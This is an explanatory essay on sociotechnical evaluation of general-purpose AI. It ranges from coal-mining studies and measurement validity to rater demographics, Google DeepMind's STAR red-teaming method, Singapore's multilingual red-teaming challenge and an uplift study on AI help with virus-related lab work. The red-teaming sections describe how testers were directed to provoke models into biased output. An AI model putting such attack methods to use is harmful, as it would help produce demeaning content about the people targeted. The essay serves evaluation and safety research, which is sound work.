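# Sociotechnical evaluation of general-purpose AI, and whether it should be mandatory in risk assessment

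## What a sociotechnical evaluation is and where the idea came from

Sociotechnical evaluation measures how an artificial intelligence (AI) system, its users and their social setting together produce or prevent harm. Most AI tests are narrower. A benchmark, for instance, is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, which the tester runs on a model without a human user. A high score on a benchmark of medical questions shows that the model can answer questions of that sort, but not whether patients describe their symptoms well enough to get a good answer or what they do with it.

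The gap is widest for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the market is its provider. A downstream provider is a company that builds another firm's model into its own product, for example a homework tutor or a tool for drafting legal letters. The system people use consists of the model plus whatever the product's maker adds, such as an interface, standing instructions, filters and sometimes a search engine. Two products built on the same model can therefore carry quite different risks, and the model's provider may know little about either product.

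Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, define evaluation broadly, as measuring an AI system's performance or impact. In exploratory evaluation, people probe a system to see what they find. In directed evaluation, they choose a target, such as bias, translate it into something observable, and measure that. They then judge the result against a standard of "good" or "safe enough", which somebody has to choose because it can't be determined by measurement.

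Evaluations inform risk assessment, in which an assessor identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe it would be, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Most evaluations help with the analysis, though an exploratory one may also reveal a risk nobody had listed. In European law, the most demanding assessments concern systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

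### Origins in coal mining and safety engineering

The term "socio-technical" comes from studies of British coal mines. Around 1950, Britain had just nationalised its pits and was mechanising them. Eric Trist, a founder of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, recalled in a 1981 history, quoted on the blog Eight to Late, that productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951) examined the miners' work group in relation to both the social structure and the technology of the job. *Socio-technical approach*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, says that the practice of treating a production unit as one socio-technical system began with that study.

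*Alternative Work Organizations*, a later study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues first published in 1963, examined the idea quantitatively by comparing two longwall faces. A longwall face is a long wall of coal that a team undercuts, blasts, clears and advances in a daily cycle of three shifts. The two faces were in the same seam at neighbouring pits and had the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with one task and its own pay. On the other, which the researchers call composite, 41 men worked as a single team, split their joint pay equally and rotated through the tasks and shifts.

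Each group on the conventional face concentrated on its own job and left problems for the next. Fillers, intent on the tons they shovelled, set roof supports with little thought for the men who would have to move them. Ancillary work took up 32% of the time at this face, and 25 of those 32 percentage points were work that one group had made for another. On the composite face the figure was 0.5%. Adjusted for its poorer haulage, the conventional face reached 78% of its estimated potential output, against 95% for the composite one. Its men missed 20.0% of possible shifts, against 8.2% on the composite face, with accidents accounting for 6.8% and 3.2% respectively. Managers had thought the conventional face was normal, and at first they did not believe that the team's organisation could be the cause.

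This compares one face of each kind, and Trist and colleagues claim to have established the direction of the difference but not its size. They expected the better conventional faces to outproduce the weaker composite ones. Still, an inspector who looked only at the cutting machines would have had no reason to expect any difference.

Safety engineers arrived at a similar view by studying accidents. Weidinger and colleagues build on the engineer Nancy Leveson's 2012 work on system safety. They write that the older approach to safety developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly constrained processes. Engineers assessed how each component or step could fail on its own, and treated the sum of those assessments as the safety of the whole. This approach stops working when software and people interact with a lot of freedom. Accidents then arise from interactions as well as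 from failed parts, so a system can be unsafe even if every component works.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) brought the argument to machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer scientists routinely describe a program by its inputs and outputs and leave out everything around it, a practice called abstraction. Researchers who wanted fairer algorithms did the same, treating fairness as a property of the model. Selbst and colleagues argue that this is an error because fairness is a property of whole social and legal systems, such as courts and labour markets, of which the model is only a part.

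Their main example is a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court hearing, which a judge uses to decide on release before trial. The tool's maker may guarantee that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity will stay below some limit, but the judge is free to ignore the score. Suppose the tool marks 30 of every 100 defendants as high risk in each of two racial groups, so its recommendations show no disparity. If the judge detains all 30 in one group but releases 10 of the 30 in the other, the court detains 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. The tool still works as its maker said it would, but the guarantee has failed because it rested on an untested assumption about the judge.

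Selbst and colleagues name five such traps, and two of the others bear on general-purpose models. The portability trap is the assumption that a tool built for one setting will work in another. They doubt that a fair tool transfers safely even between two court jurisdictions, whereas a general-purpose model is marketed as working nearly everywhere. The formalism trap concerns how fairness is defined. People disagree about what fairness means, and in law how a decision was made often matters as much as its outcome, so anyone who fixes the meaning in a formula takes a side in that disagreement.

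### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues, thirteen researchers at Google DeepMind, turned these ideas into a scheme for testing generative AI. It has three layers, which differ in what the evaluator looks at. Capability evaluation tests what a model or its components can do or tend to do, taken in isolation. The components include the training data and the filters on its output. Human interaction evaluation studies what happens to people, and to the quality of their work or decisions, when they use the system. Systemic impact evaluation measures effects on institutions, the economy, groups or the environment. (Their term "AI system" covers the model itself, with any further training and filters, at the point where it is ready to go into a product.)

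They use misinformation as a worked example of the scheme. One case they cite is from May 2023, when an AI-generated image spread on Twitter, several news outlets wrongly reported an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell.

A capability evaluation of misinformation risk measures how readily a model produces falsehoods or convincing fakes. Testers can compare its statements with Wikipedia or a database of facts, or check whether a reliable source supports them. The TruthfulQA benchmark measures how often a language model gives false answers that it learned from imitating human text. Automated scores rate how closely generated images resemble real ones, although critics have found that these scores match human perception poorly. These methods don't show whether anyone will be misled. Hardly anyone would believe a fake video of a cat scuba diving, but a genuine photograph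 with a misleading caption can deceive many people. A model's factual error rate can therefore fall without reducing the risk that people come to believe false things.

At the human interaction layer, researchers show people the output and test whether they can tell synthetic content from human work, whether they notice that a claim is false, and whether their beliefs or political attitudes shift after exposure. The results can depend on who the participants are. In one study that Weidinger and colleagues cite, people were better at spotting deepfake videos when the synthetic person matched their own demographic group. Experiments can also reveal when a safeguard backfires. Earlier research on "fake" labels found that they can make people trust the unlabelled items more, which a technical check that the labels appear correctly would not detect. Experiments cannot show how far a falsehood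 will spread outside the laboratory, or whether editors and fact-checkers will stop it. Small studies also tend to miss effects that are slight for each person but large across a population.

Systemic impact evaluation looks for those wider effects. Researchers can follow public trust in the media over time, or estimate how much false synthetic content is in circulation. Weidinger and colleagues also point to a comparison of activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. The concern is that people who get their answers from a model stop adding to a public store of knowledge. Researchers can forecast systemic effects earlier, but can observe them only after many people have used a system for a while, which is late to start designing the harm out. It is also hard to tell whether AI caused them,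 since trust in the media can fall for many other reasons.

In the Pentagon case, a capability test could have shown that a model can make a convincing picture of an explosion. Finding out whether a journalist on a deadline would believe the picture would require a study with journalists. The market dip depended on how newsrooms verify pictures and how quickly traders react to headlines, neither of which is a property of the model.

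Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the three layers by importance, and evaluators can work on all of them at once. Economists can study the effects of a comparable older technology before a new model exists, and psychologists can study at any time why people over-trust machines. Influence between the layers also runs in both directions. For example, the opinions of the people who label training data are shaped by their society and affect what the model does. The boundaries between the layers are also blurred. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system produce harmful output, counts as a capability test, but the effort it takes also indicates how hard it would be for a malicious user to do the same.

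Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient" and do not want fewer of them. Developers can run these tests while a model is still in training, without exposing the public to it, and the results can indicate where harm is likely. If a model performs much worse in some languages, the speakers of those languages are an obvious group to study next. Weidinger and colleagues also cite Collingridge's dilemma, named after a writer on technology policy, which is that a technology becomes harder to change as its effects become better known. Evaluation is therefore needed both early and late.

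The main difficulty with evaluating general-purpose models is that they have no particular context of use, and an evaluator needs to know the context if it determines whether a capability does harm. Weidinger and colleagues propose writing out hypothetical uses, starting with the high-risk ones, and testing the steps a user would take in each. They concede that this cannot replace evaluating actual uses later. The approach also gives whoever writes the list a good deal of discretion.

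### Two meanings of "sociotechnical"

So far "sociotechnical" has described a method of adding people and circumstances to a test, but other writers use the word to ask who has the power to decide what counts as harm. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, raised that question in a *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They wrote it as the British government was committing £100 million to a taskforce on AI models, and they called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports that Lazar returned to the theme at a Stanford workshop in November 2023, where he argued that goals such as "safety" require an understanding of incentives and power relations alongside deep technical work. Another speaker, Marie-Therese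 Png of Oxford, argued that power also shapes what people recognise as a risk in the first place, and that assessments of AI often leave out people in the Global South.

Some evidence suggests that who decides makes a practical difference. At the same workshop, Google DeepMind researchers presented rules for a model's behaviour that they had distilled from focus groups with four marginalised groups in the United States. These rules differed in important ways from those that developers had written. The audience had some doubts, and asked how legitimate such an exercise could be when a leading AI company runs it and its researchers do the distilling. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, applies the same concern to the tests themselves. She argues that benchmarks help to shape what a model appears to be, and that evaluators should reveal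 whose values the model expresses. Her method compares a model's answers with the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey.

Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, who finds it absurd to use the word "safety" for both threats to human civilisation and the diversity of the people in generated images. He has a point, since a single label can hide very different priorities. But his objection doesn't count against sociotechnical evaluation, because catastrophic risks also depend on people and circumstances. For hazardous biological information, Weidinger and colleagues would test whether a model can output it, how hard it is for a person to misuse it, and how a resulting biological agent might spread.

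From here on, "sociotechnical evaluation" means the method of testing that takes users and their setting into account. The question of power comes up again whenever someone must choose which harms to look for, which measure to use as a proxy for them, and how much risk is acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues say that no evaluation is neutral on these points, and they want legitimate bodies, such as democratic institutions or deliberations that include the people affected, to set the thresholds.

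## How a social harm is turned into something that can be measured

Before anyone can count the demeaning remarks in a chatbot's output, someone has to decide what makes a remark demeaning. People disagree about this, and better software won't resolve the disagreement. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the equally hard problem of defining democracy, ideology and media bias, which social scientists have worked on for over fifty years. The paper adapts a scheme that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in a political science journal in 2001.

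The scheme has four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen from that range, along with its observable signs. The measuring instrument is whatever turns those signs into data, such as instructions to raters, a scoring rule or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). The individual measurements are the numbers the instrument produces.

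### One harm at four levels

*Position* uses demeaning text as its running example. The background concept covers every social group and every sense of the word "demeaning". To systematise it, the evaluator first chooses some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. A general definition, such as text with dehumanising or offensive associations, is still too vague, so the evaluator draws on research in fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics to list specific patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. In this example, the indicator for each pattern is the number of times it occurs in a reply. The definition must also state how to combine the indicators, which here are added together.

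At the third level, the evaluator decides who will read the replies. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns in language, while members of the groups know from experience what such text is like. Crowdworkers, whom evaluators hire online for small tasks, are probably the cheapest but may need more training. All of them need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to reveal any ambiguities.

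To get to the fourth level, the evaluator needs replies to rate, and their source matters. Replies to ordinary users show how often a typical user will meet demeaning text. Replies to people trying to provoke the system are more useful to a developer building safeguards. An unreleased product has no record of ordinary use, and the evaluator can't simply reuse messages that people typed to another chatbot, because what people type depends on the system's last reply. Some evaluators simulate users instead, but then they need evidence that the simulated users behave like real ones.

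An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose an evaluator compares two chatbots on demeaning text about people with disabilities, using 1,000 replies from each. In the first row, the evaluator uses ordinary conversations, crowdworkers and the patterns above, and counts every occurrence. Each later row differs from the first in only one choice.

| Version (all figures invented) | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Which looks worse |
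|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 12 | 6 | A |
| The definition also covers calling disabled people "inspirational" | 14 | 26 | B |
| Disabled raters replace the crowdworkers | 18 | 11 | A |
| The rule counts replies with at least one occurrence | 3 | 6 | B |
| The replies come from attempts to provoke the chatbot | 40 | 95 | B |

The "inspirational" case comes from Wallach and colleagues, who imagine people with disabilities objecting that the list of patterns leaves it out. Adding it raises chatbot B's total from half of A's to nearly double, though neither chatbot has changed. In the fourth row, A's 12 occurrences are in three long replies, while B's six are in six separate replies. Whoever writes the rule for adding up occurrences makes an ethical judgment, perhaps without noticing, about whether it is worse for a few users to get many abusive remarks or for more users to get one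 each.

Machine-learning researchers often skip the second level. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, go straight from a broad definition of a stereotype to an instrument that relies on crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and they may well have decided differently from one another. The same thing happens with harms that sound more technical. To measure how much a model repeats its training data, someone has to decide whether a match of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) is enough or 50 are needed, and whether a translation counts. Wallach and colleagues note that such decisions can have significant consequences, because repetition is central to several disputes over copyright and privacy.

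### Does the number measure the harm?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers cannot measure personality directly to check a personality score. Tests for demeaning text have the same problem because evaluators have no agreed set of right answers to compare the scores with. They have to use several kinds of indirect evidence to argue that a test is valid.

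The easiest check is face validity, which is whether the test looks reasonable. A colleague might glance at the list of patterns and notice that it has no slurs. Content validity is a deeper check of whether the test covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else. The missing "inspirational" is a failure of content validity in the definition. A software bug that drops one of the patterns from the total is a failure in the instrument, even if the definition is good.

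Two further checks compare the score with other scores. Convergent validity means that the test agrees with sound measures of the same or a similar thing. If human raters and a classifier built to find the same patterns disagree widely, at least one is faulty. Discriminant validity means that the test does not agree too closely with measures of different things. Some demeaning text is hostile, but it can also be polite, and angry text may demean nobody, so a score that correlates perfectly with hostility probably measures hostility. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

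Predictive validity is whether the score predicts something outside the test. Demeaning text often follows prompts that mention the group, so the scores should help predict which prompts mentioned it. The evaluator can also check the scores against a known fact, such as that demeaning text is a common source of user complaints. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the real setting. Benchmarks tend to have low ecological validity because they have no users, which is one reason to run experiments that measure outcomes in users.

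Unlike the other kinds of validity, consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the measurement. If a developer uses the scores to suppress demeaning text, the filter may block a disabled person who asks for help writing about abuse they have suffered. This can happen even when the measurement is accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't make a measure safe to use.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how sound existing benchmarks are. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts reviewed these by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each one, an expert answered a fixed set of questions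 about the concept, tasks, scoring and claims.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the experts judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, with "harmlessness" as a typical case. So only about four in ten of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Some benchmarks (12.3%) took all their test items from readily available data, and another 27.0% took some of them from such data. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others often can't tell whether one model's small lead over another is real. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

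Of the benchmarks in the review, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the one in the key. Human ratings played some part in 13.0%. Exact matching works for arithmetic, but a question about a contested social harm has no single correct answer. The person who writes the key therefore settles the disagreement in advance, and the benchmark's users never see that disagreement.

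Bean and colleagues think a flawed benchmark can still be useful. They conclude that GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, is a generally valid test of school maths but doubtful evidence of logical reasoning in general. Models also do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that some of the originals were in their training data. A benchmark's validity therefore depends on what someone claims its scores show, and the same score can support a modest claim but not a broader one.

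Most articles in the review had only one main reviewer, and where two people reviewed the same article, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential ones. Its percentages describe only academic benchmarks up to 2024.

A second review, *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), collected 791 ethics measures from 257 computing papers and sorted them by ethical principle and by the part of the system they assess. Fairness, transparency, privacy and trust accounted for about 90% of the measures. The model was assessed by 57.3% of them, its output by 42.6%, and the interaction between user and output by 25.4% (a measure could fall under more than one heading). Dignity, the principle closest to demeaning text, was one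 of seven that shared the remaining 10% or so, and every dignity measure assessed the interaction with users. An evaluator of demeaning text will therefore find few existing measures to use. Rismani and colleagues also found little guidance on thresholds, meaning how high a score has to be before a developer should change or withhold the product.

### The raters are part of the instrument

When people disagree about what counts as harmful, the choice of raters can change the measured result as much as the choice of definition. The ratings may therefore reflect who the raters are as well as what the text says.

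Suppose a panel of five rates 100 replies for demeaning content about some group, and one of the five belongs to that group. All five flag the 10 replies that contain an open insult. The member of the group also flags 20 replies that demean it by allusion, which the other four don't recognise. Under a majority vote, each of those 20 replies passes as harmless by four votes to one. The panel therefore rates 10% of the replies as demeaning, although the group member, who has the most direct knowledge, would have said 30%. A larger panel doesn't help if its make-up stays the same, because with 50 raters, ten of them from the group, the same replies would pass by 40 votes to 10.

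This matters only if disagreement follows group lines, and there is evidence that it often does. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites research in which men rated responses as less toxic than women did. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits one model to each demographic group's safety ratings and another to the majority's verdicts. Most groups had their own rules that picked out items the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulates the small panels that companies use to rate AI-generated images. It draws five ratings at random from one demographic group and five from everyone else, repeats this 100 times for each image, and looks for images that one side would flag and the other would pass. The groups didn't always differ, and dividing the raters by age made no large difference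 for sexually explicit and violent images.

People outside a targeted group sometimes see more harm than its members do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) finds both "missed harm", which members see and others don't, and "amplified harm", where others see harm in content that members consider benign. One explanation it offers is that greater sensitivity in the United States towards certain groups leads outsiders to overestimate the harm. Matching raters to the targeted group could therefore remove false alarms as well as catch harm that outsiders miss.

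Even the question raters answer can be ambiguous. *Just a strange pic* (2025) points out that safety surveys ask people to judge "harm to others" without saying who the others are. One rater may picture the general public and another a particular minority, but their scores go into the same average.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of the literature, concludes that majority voting tends to default to a Western, white and male point of view, and it describes a shift towards methods that keep disagreement as information. The simplest method is to report the spread of ratings. In the invented panel, the report would show 10 replies that everyone flagged and 20 that only the member of the group flagged. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* proposes a stronger remedy, which is to add each under-represented group's own rules to the majority's, so that an item counts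 as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. Because the added rules can only add flags, this protects minorities from missed harm but does nothing about amplified harm. A developer who adopted it would probably block a lot of text that the people concerned don't mind.

One member can't speak for a whole group. The rater in the example may be unusually sensitive or unusually tolerant. It is sensible to recruit enough members to see how far they agree, though this costs money and is harder for small groups.

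### STAR: building the raters into the test

The most detailed attempt to put these ideas into practice is *STAR*, a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind and Google. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) designed it to fix two weaknesses of red teaming with human testers. Testers who may attack a model however they like tend to repeat familiar attacks, so some risks get hundreds of attempts and others none. The people who judge the results also often come from a narrow range of backgrounds.

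For the first problem they used parameterised instructions. A program fills in a template with values for up to five settings. The first three specify which safety rule the tester should try to make the model break, how hard to push, and what kind of use to imitate, such as a search for information. The fourth has the tester choose a topic. The fifth, used for hate speech and stereotypes, specifies the demographic group to target, which can be a combination such as Asian men. Because the program assigns most of these values at random, analysts can work out which settings made failure more likely.

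For the second problem, the researchers matched raters to the subject. Medical professionals rated the dialogues about health, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. Members of the targeted group rated hate speech and stereotypes about that group. Two raters scored each dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and explained their scores in writing. If the scores were two or more steps apart, an arbitrator with the same kind of expertise read both explanations and added a third rating. All three ratings stayed in the data.

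The study produced 8,360 dialogues with an unnamed Google model in January 2024, so its failure rates are out of date. Raters from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule on hate speech or stereotypes in 45% of cases. For raters from outside the group, the paper's text gives 30% but its results table gives 39%. The 39% figure is more plausible because the table also lists 41% for each of the two rules separately, so the gap is probably about six percentage points. The gap was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%), but the gap for stereotypes (44% against 41%) could easily be chance.

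The written explanations help show where the difference came from. Members of a group more often objected when the model alluded to the group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Outsiders were more likely to object when the model failed to contradict a user's hateful statement, and more willing to excuse a reply that came with a disclaimer. Some disagreements had nothing to do with identity. Raters differed over whether a fictional story containing stereotypes breaks a rule against them. This disagreement comes from a gap in the systematised concept, which choosing different raters cannot fix.

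These results show that matched raters give different answers, but not that their answers are more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues treat lived experience as a form of expertise, and argue that the people a remark is about have the best claim to judge whether it offends. On that view, the higher rate is a better measurement, but someone who rejects the view will conclude that the two groups have different standards. More data from the same experiment could not settle which interpretation is right.

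Some of STAR's other findings don't depend on that argument. Random assignment showed that the model's failures for combinations of race and gender were not simply the sum of its failures for each. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women, which testing race and gender separately would have missed. The claim about coverage is weaker. STAR concentrated on its intended targets, but the comparison with earlier red-teaming exercises used data that other teams had collected for other purposes. STAR's dialogues also matched real complaints poorly. About 30% of a sample of conversations flagged by real users concerned advice and recommendations, compared with roughly 1% of the STAR dialogues.

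Half of the attacks on each group came from its own members, who were expected to know the relevant slurs and tropes best, but their attacks were no more successful than those of outsiders. Attacking is also more unpleasant than judging. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out that a red teamer has to deliberately draw harmful content out of the model and then evaluate it, and it studies how this affects members of stigmatised groups. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, found that testing generative AI carried more severe psychological risks than testing traditional software, and that workers from marginalised groups were increasingly doing it. STAR's evidence supports asking members of the targeted groups to judge the model's output. It gives less reason to ask them to attack, although their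 attacks may still resemble real abuse more closely.

STAR also covered only English, and its demographic labels covered only race and gender. A template can direct testers only towards harms its designers thought to include. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), red-teaming exercises rarely formalise harms such as misgendering, cultural erasure and coded hate speech, which may matter more to marginalised users than the harms developers have in mind.

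### Singapore's multilingual challenge

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) began a red-teaming exercise by asking local experts what the harms were. It ran the exercise in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an in-person round with 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. A further 308 people from seven countries took part online.

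Before the testing, the experts met in virtual workshops and named the main bias concerns in each country. They started from the categories of an existing benchmark, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, but found gaps. India's experts added caste, because a benchmark with American categories could not have recorded a caste stereotype. In the terms of *Position*, they revised the systematised concept before anyone built an instrument.

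The participants tested four models: SEA-LION from AI Singapore, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Cohere's Aya and Meta's Llama 3.1. They worked in English and in Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai or Vietnamese, with Tamil added in the online round. They did not know which model they were using, and had instructions to write as an ordinary, well-meaning user would. Trained annotators then checked each flagged response against written guidelines. They accepted 1,335 of 2,209 in the in-person round and 1,887 of 3,104 online. Even among experts, about two in five flagged responses failed to meet the guidelines.

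Questions that invited flattering stereotypes were especially effective at drawing biased answers from the models. Participants asked which Chinese city is the richest or which South Korean province has the prettiest people. Members of the targeted groups in STAR had also objected to flattering stereotypes, which a safeguard designed to detect hostile language is likely to miss.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* reports that 86.1% of the successful attempts in the in-person round took a single prompt, but the organisers had designed the scoring to encourage single prompts because these are easier to turn into a benchmark. It also reports that 69.4% of the successes were in regional languages and 30.6% in English, and takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. These shares don't show how often attempts in each language succeeded, and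 people may find it easier to provoke a model in the language they know best. IMDA acknowledges the influence of language skills and calls its findings "indicative signals".

The suspicion about languages has held up reasonably well. In the 2026 edition of the challenge, participants from 14 countries tested applications for leaks of private data instead of bias. A summary on the page for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports inconsistent security behaviour and inadequate protection across languages. Other researchers have turned to fixed tests, which are cheaper to repeat than an event with hundreds of people. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset for testing models in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. A fixed test can preserve the local knowledge used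 to build it, but it will not detect stereotypes that become common later.

### Whose values does the score contain?

A sceptic can object that these methods only put numbers on the evaluators' own values, and the objection is largely correct. Evaluators choose the groups, the definition, the raters and the rule for combining results, but the final percentage looks like a fact about the model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* similarly argues that a single label on a test item can encode one group's idea of harm. Even a careful evaluator who measures demeaning text about women, people over 40 and people with disabilities gives less priority to every group not on that list.

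Johnson would meet the objection by having evaluators report a distribution of values instead of a verdict on what the model ought to be. This is a good remedy for false precision, but a developer must either release a product or not, so someone has to turn the distribution into a yes or a no. Weidinger and colleagues used arbitrators in STAR because red teaming has to end in a clear recommendation.

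Wallach and colleagues reply that writing the definition down separately lets other people contest it. Few disabled people will want to inspect a scoring program's code, and those who did would have trouble finding the value judgements in it. But they can read a one-page list of what counts as demeaning, see that "inspirational" is missing and say so. The evaluator can then add it or explain in public why not. Values also enter a benchmark that has no explicit definition, through the crowdworkers' own assumptions, but they are much harder to challenge there.

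This reply works only if the evaluator publishes the definition and has some reason to listen. A company can invite comments on its list of harms and ignore them all. Wallach and colleagues admit that better measurement does not by itself lead to better policy. Their scheme also gives outsiders no power to change a definition or to make a company measure a harm it would rather leave out.

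## What studies with real users find that benchmarks miss

In a study with about 1,300 people, Andrew Bean and other researchers at Oxford gave medical cases to language models alone and to people who could consult the same models. The models alone did much better than the people. People left out details that the models needed, and they often failed to pick the right suggestion out of the replies.

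The part of the study that involves people is a human interaction evaluation. Researchers call such an evaluation an uplift study when it compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system.

### How a controlled study is run

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report an uplift study on one of the gravest worries about AI, that it could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Because the participants were novices, the study can't show how much the same models would help a trained virologist.

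Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that had only the internet. Without random assignment, any difference in results could come from the people, since those who choose to use a chatbot may be keener or more skilled than those who don't. The comparison group also needs whatever its members would use if the AI didn't exist. If it had had no internet access, the study would have credited the models with help that a search engine can provide. The researchers blocked AI tools and messaging apps on that group's computers. Four of its members later admitted to some use of AI, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

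The participants worked on five laboratory tasks, three of which make up the core sequence for producing a virus. Before the work began, the researchers publicly registered their main outcome, which was the share of people in each group who completed all three core tasks. Registration stops researchers from measuring many outcomes and reporting whichever one looks interesting. With 20 unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, they could expect one "significant" result by chance alone. Hong and colleagues later made some changes, including a lower pass mark for one task and a different statistical test, but they did so before they knew which results belonged to which group. Two couriers collected the samples under coded names and mixed the groups together, so the staff who measured the samples couldn't favour either group. The participants knew whether they had a chatbot.

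The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Asking beginners to make a pathogen would have been unethical, so the tasks used harmless materials and did not combine into a complete procedure. An ethics board approved the protocol, the participants gave written consent and had safety training, and advisers from biosecurity and national security decided whether the results were safe to publish. These precautions made the trial less realistic. A real attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, and the participants did none of that.

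### What the biology trial found

By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning laboratory work and troubleshooting failed experiments. Hong and colleagues chose their models based on these scores and used versions without the filters that block dangerous requests. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with the models would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of people without them.

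Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the task (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The forecasters had overestimated both groups, especially the one with models.

Records of what people did suggest some reasons. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes on the DNA assembly task. On that task, people with models asked for materials sooner than people without them, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Two in five of those with models never uploaded a picture to one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with models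 came to consider them less useful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

Some of the secondary results favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which is a significant difference. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that having a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome, but it is still the best available estimate of the size of the effect.

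### How large an effect the trial could have detected

It would be easy to read 5.2% against 6.6% as evidence that the models of 2025 were safe. But a study of 153 people can reveal only fairly large effects, and a standard formula gives an idea of how large:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

In this formula, n is the number of people needed in each group, p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the success rate with it. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a difference that really exists. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂, detecting a small difference requires very large groups.

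If p₁ is the observed rate of 6.6% and p₂ is 22%, the numerator is 7.84 × (0.062 + 0.172), or about 1.83, and the denominator is 0.154², or about 0.0237. Dividing them gives 77 people per group, which is almost exactly what the trial had. Detecting smaller effects would require much larger groups.

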